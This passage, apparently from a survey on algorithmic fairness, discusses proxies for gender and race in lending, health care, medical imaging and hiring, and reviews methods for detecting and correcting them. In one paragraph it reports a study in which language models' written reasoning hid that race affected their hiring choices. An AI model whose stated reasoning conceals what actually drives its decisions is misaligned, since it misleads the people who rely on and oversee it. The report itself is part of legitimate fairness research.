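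Kelley and colleagues also tested how well the remaining features revealed gender. A second model predicted it with up to 91% accuracy. For comparison, always guessing "man" would be right 80% of the time if 80% of borrowers were men, as in the stylised example. A proxy this strong could worry a regulator, but it also made it possible to correct for bias. Lenders that used the predicted gender in place of the missing attribute reduced discrimination by almost 70% and made slightly more profit.

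### When exclusion left little gap

A model can treat groups similarly even when the attribute can be recovered. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, used data on 30,000 credit-card accounts from Taiwan, with gender removed, to train models that predict default. They tried twelve set-ups, half of which also left out other personal details such as age, education and marital status. In all twelve, men and women had similar error rates and received favourable predictions at nearly the same rate. The ratio of favourable rates reached 0.99 in one set-up, compared with the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

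Navya and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as having hidden bias. Other models could predict gender from the remaining features with an AUC of up to 0.65. Age and marital status contributed most to those predictions, and credit limits and recent bills contributed some. They also used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features, and found that age and marital status weighed more heavily in predictions for women, while education weighed more heavily for men.

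That seems too strong. An AUC of 0.65 is a fairly weak signal, and feature contributions can differ between men and women because the two groups have different ages or marriage rates. If the decisions and errors are about equal for men and women, it is hard to say who has been harmed. The more natural reading is that gender was excluded and little went wrong by the usual group measures. But every model left gender out, so the study can't show whether including it would have widened the gap.

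A second recent study, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), reports a much worse outcome, but its figures are inconsistent. It examines 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe and reports that a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group had an approval rate only 0.67 times that of other applicants, although the model did not use group membership. Yet the table of model coefficients includes one for group membership. The ratio and the reported gap of 5.7 percentage points also imply approval rates of only about 17% and 12%. Approval here means that the model predicts repayment, and about 85% of borrowers repaid, so a model that approved so few could not have reached the reported accuracy of 78.5%. Until someone explains these figures, the study is weak evidence about the effect of leaving out group membership.

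### Complaints and enforcement

The most famous credit complaint was also poor evidence. In 2019 the Apple Card faced accusations of sex discrimination after some women received lower credit limits than their husbands or no card at all. INSEAD Knowledge describes a husband whose credit line was 20 times his wife's, even though she had the better credit record. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no violation of fair lending law. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic and Normative Implications of Algorithmic Credit Scoring* (2023), the regulator concluded that the differences had valid reasons.

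Not knowing applicants' gender is a weak defence, but examples from a handful of married couples can't show that the card's model was unfair to women. Showing that would require comparing many men and women with similar finances.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by Massachusetts. The state's attorney general objected to Earnest's use of the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former borrowers who default on their student loans. Earnest used this rate to assess people who wanted to refinance, so an applicant's score depended partly on how other people from the same college had repaid. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the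 allegations were true or how large any disadvantage was.

### Health care and the choice of label

Credit models predict default, which is at least close to what lenders care about, but a widely used American health-care algorithm predicted the wrong thing. Hospitals used the algorithm, which did not use race, to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

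Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, and would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify.

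The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent an average of roughly $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A low predicted cost could therefore mean either good health or too little treatment.

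This case is useful because Obermeyer and colleagues could change the label without changing the inputs. In new models that still excluded race, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the models predicted cost and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Searching for proxies among the inputs would have missed the main fault, which was the choice of label. Adding race might have made the bias worse, because a model that predicts cost could then have learned directly that Black patients cost less.

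### Clinical formulas without race

Doctors have also removed race from formulas that used to include it. One of these formulas uses the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. For the same creatinine level, the older American formula gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function, which could delay referral to a specialist or for a transplant.

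Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared several equations with direct measurements of kidney filtration. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Dropping only the race term produced an underestimate of 7.1. Refitting the whole equation without race reduced the underestimate to 3.6, but the new equation overestimated kidney function in everyone else by 3.9.

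How race was removed mattered a great deal, and simply deleting its term from the equation gave the least accurate estimates. Even the refitted equation spread the error between the groups without removing it. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and brought the groups closer together. American kidney specialists adopted the refitted equation in 2021. That seems reasonable, given how small the remaining errors are and how much the old overestimate could harm a Black patient waiting for a transplant.

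In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found that a model of colorectal cancer risk underestimated Black participants' risk when it left out race. They studied 77,836 American adults. A family history of the disease predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants, perhaps because Black families' records were less complete, but the model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone. Adding race increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group, whose members might then be offered screening earlier.

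None of this makes exclusion a mistake in every medical model. In at least one hospital study, removing features did reduce unequal error rates.

### Race in medical images

A model can sometimes infer race from data that has no race column to delete, such as images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. On chest X-rays the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists cannot generally tell race from such images.

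Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the source of the signal. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the mix of diseases in the images did little better at 0.61. The networks could still identify race after heavy filtering removed much of the visible detail. The information does not seem to sit in any one part of the image, which makes it difficult to remove by hand.

Neural networks may be able to predict race from chest x-rays partly because of how hospitals take the images. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, Lotter (2024) found that technical factors such as patient position and image processing affected the networks' predictions of race. Making a diagnostic model depend less on these factors also reduced the difference between groups in missed diagnoses. The racial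 signal in the images is therefore not purely anatomical, though technical factors may not account for all of it.

The 2022 study showed that networks can identify race, but it did not show whether diagnostic models use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined that question in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They found that models which encoded more demographic information tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups, and concluded that the models were using demographics as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Corrections that evened out error rates on data from the original hospitals often failed to do so at new ones.

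### Hiring and written language

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool shows that a résumé can still contain signs of the applicant's sex after explicit mentions are removed. Amazon began building the tool in 2014 and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the company removed names and gender from the data. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool still marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

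Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral to the terms they had found, but they could not rule out that it would use others, and the company abandoned the project. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* treats the case as one of historical bias in the training data. That is surely part of the explanation, since signs of sex help a model find people who resemble past recruits at a mostly male company. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. No one has published a measure of the gap, so the case is better evidence of how proxies work than of how much harm they do.

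A large language model can pick up a person's background from the way they write, even if they never mention it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked them to judge the writers, without mentioning race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial, they convicted 68.7% of these writers, compared with 62.1% of writers of standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they sentenced 27.7% of writers of African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of writers of standard English.

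Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more positive, but it did not remove the effect of dialect. The trials were artificial, and the newest model tested was GPT-4, which is several generations old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows why checking for explicit statements about race is not enough.

Later tests on hiring found bias in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had commercial and open models decide which candidates to interview. Simple instructions not to discriminate worked when the prompts were minimal, but stopped working when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The models then favoured Black candidates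 over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

Removing names did not solve this. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer a candidate's race from subtler cues, such as attendance at a historically Black college, and that their decisions shifted accordingly. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this, so an employer reading it would have had no reason to suspect that race affected the decision.

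## Detecting hidden dependencies among the remaining features

An analyst who deletes S from a model's inputs can keep a copy to measure how much the remaining features reveal about S. If nobody recorded S, the analyst has to estimate it first, which adds errors. The usual check is to correlate each feature with S, one at a time. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites a study of fair-lending practitioners, who look for variables highly correlated with a protected attribute and often sort them into green, yellow and red lists.

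### What correlation misses

Suppose each person has two features, the results of two fair coin tosses, and S is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match.

| First coin | Second coin | S | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Half of the people whose first coin is 1 have S = 1, and so do half of the people whose first coin is 0. The first coin's correlation with S is therefore zero. The same is true of the second coin, and the coins are not correlated with each other. Both features would go on the green list, yet anyone who sees both knows S with certainty. More data would not reveal the dependency, because the true correlations are zero.

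Real features rarely fit this pattern exactly, but they could fit it loosely. If one group in a town lives mostly in old flats and new houses, and the other mostly in new flats and old houses, neither the age nor the type of a home predicts a resident's group well by itself, but the two together do.

The harm from such a dependency depends partly on the model. The lender approved 70% of one group and 40% of another, equally qualified group. A decision tree trained on those decisions can split on the first coin and then on the second, reproducing the full 30-point gap. A logistic regression that adds up a weighted value for each coin would reproduce none of the gap, because neither coin alone predicts the old decisions.

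Correlation can also miss a single feature's dependency on group membership if the relationship is far from linear. Sharma simulated several kinds of feature, each for 10,000 people, a fifth of whom belonged to the group of interest. In one, the group's share rose smoothly with the feature's value. In another, it jumped within one range of values. A third was a yes-or-no feature that applied to only 1% of people, most of them group members. These are the results for the strongest dependency of each kind.

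| Kind of feature | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information | Distance correlation | Highest group share in any region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.315 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Pocket | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.147 | 0.17 | 91% |
| Rare value | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 92% |

The last column is Sharma's own test, which divides a feature's values into regions and returns the group's highest share of any region. It flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold

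T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times likelier members must be than non-members to fall in the region. With π = 0.2 and B = 19, the threshold is about 83%. Adjusting for group size matters because a fixed threshold of 95% would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

This test finds pockets that an average hides. But the analyst must choose the size of the regions, and if they are tiny, some will fill up with group members by chance. The test would also pass both coins, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass and still reveal the group together. The simulated pockets were also the kind the test was built to find. Sharma works for the lending platform Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

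### Predicting the attribute from everything else

The natural way to test all the features together is to train a classifier to predict S from them and measure its AUC on people outside the training data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) call this measure sAUC in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A high sAUC on new people shows that the features carry information about S, but a low one shows only that this classifier failed to find any. In the two-coin example, a logistic regression gets 0.5, while a tree that splits on both coins gets 1. Even a tree can fail, because many tree-growing programs add a split only if it immediately improves the predictions, and splitting on one coin alone does not. So it is worth training several kinds of classifier before calling a dataset free of proxies. Ceccon and colleagues used logistic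 regression for their tables of personal data, so their figures for those datasets may be too low.

Some studies report accuracy instead, which has to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. In *Towards Assumption-free Bias Mitigation*, Chang, Han and colleagues (2023) predicted sex in the Adult census data with 87% accuracy and race in a dataset of law students with 94%. About 68% of the people in Adult are men, so always guessing "male" would be right about 68% of the time. If nearly all the law students belonged to one racial group, 94% could be little or no better than always guessing that group.

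The sAUC is also an average over everyone. Sharma's rare value identified a few people almost perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.51. A single number for the whole dataset also doesn't show which features are responsible.

### Mutual information and kernel measures

Mutual information does not require a classifier and detects relationships of any shape. Each coin alone carries 0 bits of information about S, but the pair carries 1 bit, which is all the information in S. To find such a dependency, the analyst has to measure the right combination of features, and a dataset with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

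Measuring all the features at once avoids that search but needs too much data. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, while Adult has about 48,000 records. If most of the combinations that occur belong to only one person each, those combinations seem to determine S perfectly, and a naive estimate comes out near its maximum even when the features are unrelated to S. Testing a classifier on new people avoids this problem because memorising individuals doesn't help it predict S for others.

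Like sAUC, mutual information gives little weight to rare values. In the Adult dataset, Sharma found that being born in the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam did. Being born in one of those three countries is much stronger evidence that a person belongs to the group, but the US-born category affects the average more because it is large.

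Kernel measures, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, compare people in pairs using a kernel, a formula for how similar two people are. If people with similar features also tend to have the same value of the sensitive feature S, the measure is above zero. Distance correlation is closely related but uses distances instead of similarities.

In the coin example, two random people with the same S have either identical coins, at a distance of 0, or opposite values on both, at a distance of √2, so their average distance is about 0.71. Two people with different S always differ on exactly one coin, so their distance is 1. People in the same group are closer on average, which reveals the joint dependency even though neither coin is correlated with S on its own.

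If the analyst had used squared distances, both averages would have been 1 and the dependency would have gone undetected. The choice of kernel therefore matters, although some standard kernels can detect any dependency given enough data. To judge whether a result could be due to chance, the analyst can shuffle S among the people many times and count how often the shuffled data gives a value at least as high as the original.

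These measures still don't identify the features responsible, and dozens of irrelevant features can obscure the effect of two informative ones on the distances. They also take a lot of computation on large datasets. Comparing everyone in the Adult dataset would involve more than a billion pairs.

### Finding the features that act together

Experts can narrow the search by identifying which features are related to S. An earlier method assumed that age, relationship and marital status were the features related to gender in the Adult dataset. Chang and colleagues trained a linear model to predict gender and found that its weights did not match this list.

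They built a neural network, FairInt, to find the relevant features automatically. One part of it learns to reconstruct S from the other features, which means that training still requires the true values. Another part scores how strongly the reconstructed attribute, ŝ, matches each feature c, and turns the scores into attention weights:

weight of c = exp(score of ŝ with c) / sum of exp(score of ŝ with each feature)

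The features with the highest weights are the suspected sources of bias. FairInt then tries to correct for them, but Chang and colleagues also tested the detector without the corrections. On Adult, the demographic parity gap was 0.193, compared with 0.186 for an ordinary network, and the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 0.135, compared with 0.101. Both measures were also higher than for the ordinary network on the other three datasets. They take this as evidence that the detector finds biased interactions.

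That is plausible, but the network had also received a reconstruction of S as an input, which could have widened the gaps even if the attention weights were wrong. The weights always add up to 1, so some feature ranks highest even when no feature is related to S. They also link S to one feature at a time, so in the coin example they could at best highlight both coins, without showing that each is useless without the other. A dataset with a planted interaction of this kind would be a stricter test.

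### Whether the model uses the proxy

Feature-attribution scores such as SHAP measure which features a trained model relies on, whereas the tests so far measure what a model could learn about S. For each person, SHAP gives every feature a contribution, and these contributions add up to the difference between that person's prediction and the model's average prediction.

Suppose a model predicts 1 for people whose coins differ and 0 for everyone else, and its average prediction is 0.5. For a person whose coins differ, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and SHAP splits this difference into 0.25 for each coin because both matter equally. The scores correctly show that the model relies on both coins, but not that the coins together determine S, which has no score because it is not an input.

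An analyst who still has S can compare the scores between groups, and here they would differ sharply. But scores can also differ for harmless reasons, as we saw with the Taiwanese credit-card data. And if ten weak proxies together predict S, each may get a score too small to notice. SHAP can therefore show which features to examine, but it can't show that a feature matters because of its link to S.

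*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as having proxy use if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with S and also affects the final decision, and provides a test for this. In the paper's examples, a bank knows applicants' zip codes, two of which are mostly white and two mostly black. If the bank lends only in the two white areas, it is using zip code as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white area and one black area, its lending rule is unrelated to race, even though it could infer most applicants' race from their zip codes.

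A more devious bank could hide its discrimination. Suppose half of the applicants of each race are keen to borrow and half are lukewarm. The bank approves the keen applicants in white areas and the lukewarm ones in black areas, expecting the lukewarm applicants to turn the loan down. Approval rates are 50% for both races, so the demographic parity gap is zero, but the bank's program still contains a step that sorts people by race and treats them differently. Datta and colleagues look inside the program to find steps like this.

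Their algorithm goes through every sub-expression of a model, such as a branch of a decision tree. For each one, with output U, it calculates the association with S:

d(U, S) = 1 − [H(U | S) + H(S | U)] / H(U, S)

H(S | U) is the uncertainty about S that remains once someone knows U, H(U | S) is the reverse, and H(U, S) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if U and S are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Requiring prediction in both directions matters because the features together can often predict S, so a test that checked only for this would reject most models. The algorithm also measures the influence of U by replacing its value with that of another random person and counting how often the decision changes. It flags any sub-expression that exceeds a chosen threshold on both measures.

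Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset without gender and found that it split first on relationship status. The categories include "husband" and "wife", so this split was close to using gender directly. They also trained a tree on data from 125 Japanese credit applicants, again without gender. The tree's association with gender was only 0.005, but that of its first split, on joblessness, was 0.020. Both associations are small and come from a small sample, and a lender could argue that joblessness is a legitimate reason to refuse credit.

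In a third example, they examined the promotion rule for New Haven firefighters that led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The association with race was 0.044 for the rule as a whole, but 0.051 for its lieutenant branch and 0.060 for its captain branch. Looking only at the final decisions would have missed some of the link.

The method needs access to the model's inner workings, and Datta and colleagues implemented it for linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists. It can miss many weak proxies that have a large effect together. It also depends on how the program is written, so someone could evade it by rewriting the same rule in a different form. This weakness is hard to avoid because no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements for proxy use, as Datta and colleagues proved. A person also has to judge whether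 each flagged use is acceptable.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Causal graphs can make that judgement explicit. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a path is a chain of arrows. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) illustrates this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their admission rate was slightly higher than men's after adjusting for department.

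The graph has one path directly from gender to admission and another through the choice of department. In a simple linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the effects along its arrows. Suppose that being a woman raises the chance of choosing a competitive department by 30 percentage points, and that this choice lowers the chance of admission by 20 percentage points. The path through department then contributes 0.30 × −0.20, or −6 points. If the direct path adds 2 points, the total is −4. These separate amounts are called path-specific effects, and a correlation between gender and admission would show only their sum.

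Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a resolving variable if we accept its influence as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path leads to it from S without passing through a resolving variable. This standard is sceptical because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects might not accept department choice as a justification.

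The more permissive standard allows every path except those through variables that we have labelled as proxies. It asks what would happen if we set a proxy P to a chosen value for everyone, written do(P = p). A model with output R has no proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for every pair of values p and p′. (The outer P stands for probability.) If the proxy is a person's name, changing the names on the applications must not change the distribution of scores. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on names because it is hard even to imagine changing someone's race while keeping everything else the same.

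Under this standard, leaving the proxy out of the model is enough if it does not affect any of the remaining features. But the standard is narrow, because those features can still reveal S through paths that nobody has labelled as proxies.

Ordinary data does not show what an intervention would do. First names predict occupation because sex influences both, but changing a man's name to a woman's on a form would not change his job. Kilbertus and colleagues prove a stronger limit with two scenarios that produce exactly the same data. In one, the sensitive feature S affects a qualification, which in turn affects the outcome. In the other, S affects the outcome directly, and the "qualification" is just the sum of S and another feature. The best predictor gives each person the same score in both scenarios. If we accept the qualification as a resolving variable, only the second scenario has unresolved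 discrimination.

No statistical test on the data can tell these scenarios apart without further assumptions, so the analyst has to defend the causal graph with outside knowledge, such as how an employer awarded the qualification. Causal analysis is the most informative of these methods when the graph is right, but two experts who draw different arrows can reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

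### When proxies meet biased labels

Ceccon and colleagues measured how much proxies matter when the labels are biased. They used seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images, and analysed the Adult dataset twice with different protected attributes. The positive label represented the outcome they treated as desirable, such as a high income or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged so they could evaluate models trained on biased labels against the original ones.

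They repeated each experiment ten times, using models with no fairness correction. The table gives average equal opportunity gaps, where 0.08 means 8 percentage points. The tabular results are for logistic regression.

| Dataset and attribute | sAUC | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
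| Crime, ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas reoffending, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Consistent with the loyalty-card arithmetic, the gap grew most in the four cases with the strongest proxies, by 0.27 to 0.47, and did not change significantly in the two cases with the weakest proxies.

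Biased labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is stable. On Adult, changing all of women's positive labels lowered the model's true positive rate for women from 0.53 to 0.05, while the rate for men only went from 0.61 to 0.60. On Compas, the rate fell sharply for both groups, from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants, because the model could not distinguish the groups well enough to limit the harm to one of them.

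Eight comparisons are not many, and the datasets differ in more than their proxies, so Ceccon and colleagues also varied proxy strength within the same dataset. They removed the feature most correlated with S, retrained the models, and repeated this until S could be predicted no better than by chance. As sAUC fell, changing the labels widened the equal opportunity gap less. The effect was clearer for gender in Adult than for race in Folktables, where the proxies were already weak. In a separate test with unchanged labels, removing just the most correlated feature greatly reduced unfairness by marital status in Adult but made almost no difference in Folktables.

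This is good evidence that proxies amplify label bias, but weaker evidence for deleting features as a remedy, because using fewer features can narrow a gap by itself, as in Gillis's mortgage exercise. The procedure also chooses features by correlation, so it would not remove either coin.

Missing data on the disadvantaged group mattered less than Ceccon and colleagues had expected from earlier research. Leaving the group out of training entirely had little effect on most of the gaps, though for gender in the Adult dataset the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a slightly smaller average gap in six of the eight cases than including it did, but most of these differences were within the noise.

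They also tried to detect label bias directly, by comparing how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group. On nearly every dataset, their measure rose as they changed more labels, though it barely rose on Compas. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased labels from real differences between groups.

### From a dependency to an unfair decision

The chest X-rays had the strongest proxies, with an sAUC of 0.998, but before anyone changed the labels, the model found disease almost equally often in men and women, with a gap of only 0.01. An auditor who looked only at sAUC would have ranked this dataset as the worst. The proxies made the model vulnerable to biased labels but did not create a gap on their own.

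A dependency can also be legitimate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst's legal argument that criteria genuinely relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies for group membership. If income predicts both repayment and race, a test that finds the link to race can't show whether a lender should use income.

An analyst can show that a model's decisions depend on a proxy by changing the proxy and watching the output. Showing that S caused the difference in the original outcomes is harder, because it requires comparing people who are alike in other respects. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) makes such comparisons using propensity scores, each person's estimated probability of belonging to the group given their other features. Simple comparisons often overstated discrimination against women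 in the Adult dataset, but they understated discrimination in a second dataset, about membership of a black-majority community.

A propensity score comes from the same kind of classifier used to compute sAUC. When sAUC is close to 1, almost everyone in one group has a high score and almost everyone in the other has a low one, which leaves few similar people to compare. Strong proxies are therefore easy to detect, but they make it hard to show from the data alone that an unequal outcome was unfair. In Adult, an analyst comparing male and female husbands with the same job and education would find almost no women to include.

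## Correcting the bias without reinforcement learning

An analyst who finds a harmful dependency on S can correct it by changing which features the model uses, the values of those features, how the model is trained, or the decisions based on its scores. Surveys usually call the first two pre-processing, the third in-processing and the last post-processing. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, put the number of published methods in the hundreds, but most are variations on a few ideas.

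### Choosing features

The crudest method is to rank the features by their correlation with S and delete the highest-ranked ones. These features are hard to guess. In Gillis's mortgage data, ordinary underwriting variables predicted whether a borrower was black more accurately than zip codes did, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) by FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation. But a ranking by correlation does not account for how much each feature helps the model.

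Fair feature selection takes both into account. A simple version builds the list one feature at a time, always adding the feature with the highest

benefit = gain in AUC − w × increase in the gap between groups

where w is a number the designer chooses. Suppose one feature would add 0.020 to the AUC and 0.05 to the gap, while another would add 0.015 and 0.01. With w = 0, the program picks the first. With w = 0.2, the benefits are 0.010 and 0.013, so it picks the second. It retrains the model to test each candidate and stops when no remaining feature has a positive benefit.

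Because the program measures the gap in a retrained model's decisions, it can detect some combinations of features that correlations miss. If a decision tree already uses both coins from the earlier example, deleting either one removes the whole 30-point gap. But a program that only adds features would measure no effect from the first coin, so it would never detect the effect of the pair. Testing every possible list of features is rarely practical, since 30 features make more than a billion lists.

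Causal feature selection starts from a list of resolving variables, the features whose influence the designer accepts, such as department choice in the Berkeley example. The program then keeps another feature only if it is unrelated to S among people who match on those variables. It would keep an exam score that differs between men and women overall if the score did not differ among applicants to the same department. This method keeps more useful information than deleting everything correlated with S, but testing features one at a time would again keep both coins.

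### Removing the correlation from the data

Instead of deleting a feature, a designer can subtract the part of it that S predicts. CorrelationRemover, a tool in the open-source library Fairlearn, does this with linear regression. For one feature x and a protected attribute s coded as 0 or 1, the corrected feature is

x′ = x − b × (s − average of s), with b = Cov(x, s) / Var(s)

In the loyalty-card example, if s is 1 for A and 0 for B, then b is the difference in card ownership between the two groups, which is 0.6. The tool therefore subtracts 0.3 from each value in A and adds 0.3 to each value in B.

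| | Has card | No card | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The averages are now equal and the correlation with S is zero. A linear regression trained on the lender's old decisions would give the corrected feature no weight and score everyone at 0.55, as intended.

But each of the four values now occurs in only one group. A decision tree could identify everyone's group from this feature alone, and it would score group A at 0.70 and group B at 0.40. The corrected card therefore brings back the full 30-point gap, up from 10.8 points with the original card.

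Real features usually take many values, so the groups overlap more and the result is rarely this bad, but a linear projection equalises only the averages. Differences in spread or shape remain, as do combinations such as the two coins. The tool also needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision to subtract the right amount.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested CorrelationRemover and learned fair representations on five prediction tasks built from US census data. Learned fair representations replace each person's record with a coded version meant to hide the group. When combined with gradient boosting, both methods gave poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on all five tasks. Learned fair representations could make the gap small, but only by losing a lot of accuracy.

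*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that changing the data can destroy legitimate patterns, often with no guarantee about how much accuracy the final model will lose. The advantage is that any kind of model can use the corrected data.

### Changing the training

Reweighting leaves the features alone and makes some training examples count more than others. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) classes it as pre-processing, although the weights take effect during training. A common formula is

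weight = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

where P(s) is the group's share of the examples, P(y) is the label's share, and P(s, y) is the share with both. These are the weights for the lender's past decisions.

| | Examples | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 700 | 0.79 | 550 |
| A, refused | 300 | 1.50 | 450 |
| B, approved | 400 | 1.38 | 550 |
| B, refused | 600 | 0.75 | 450 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 55%. The loyalty card no longer helps predict the label, so a model trained on the weighted data scores everyone at 0.55. Unlike CorrelationRemover, reweighting doesn't require data on anyone's group after training.

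Reweighting works here because the labels were biased. In the unbroken-employment example, both groups repay equally often, so every weight is 1 and the 12-point gap in average scores stays. If 70% and 40% were the true rates, the weights in the table would train the model on false repayment rates.

A second approach adds fairness to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

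The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a gap between groups. Because the gap in yes-or-no decisions changes in jumps, designers usually replace it with a smoother measure, such as the difference in average scores. Training with several values of λ produces a range of models, from the most accurate to the most equal.

Designers can also set a limit, for example that true positive rates may differ between groups by at most 5 points. An algorithm called exponentiated gradient reduction trains a model, checks which limits the model breaks, reweights the examples to penalize those violations more heavily, and trains again. The final classifier is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, this took about ten times as long as training an ordinary gradient boosting model.

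Adversarial debiasing trains two networks against each other. The first, the predictor, gives each person a score. The second, the adversary, guesses S from that score, and training makes its guesses as accurate as possible. The predictor's training then minimises

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

so the predictor does better when the adversary does worse. With one loyalty card, the adversary would see scores of 0.64 and 0.46 and could guess the group correctly 80% of the time. If λ is high enough, training pushes the two scores together until the adversary can do no better than a coin toss.

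This version is designed to achieve demographic parity. If the adversary is also given the true label, differences in the groups' repayment rates no longer help it, and the goal becomes equalized odds. In many versions, the adversary takes as input the predictor's internal representation, the numbers the predictor computes before producing a score.

An adversary may fail to find S simply because it is too weak. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 models on the Adult data, with age as the protected attribute, and on images of handwritten digits, with the background colour or the position of a small box as the protected attribute. To check for a weak adversary, they then froze the networks and trained a new classifier to predict S from the internal representation.

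S was still recoverable, often more easily than from uncorrected networks. Age, one of 112 features in the Adult data, was easier to remove than the background colour of an image. The corrected networks still gave fairer results than the uncorrected ones. Reddy and colleagues suspect that this came mainly from how the methods balance groups during training, not from removing information about S.

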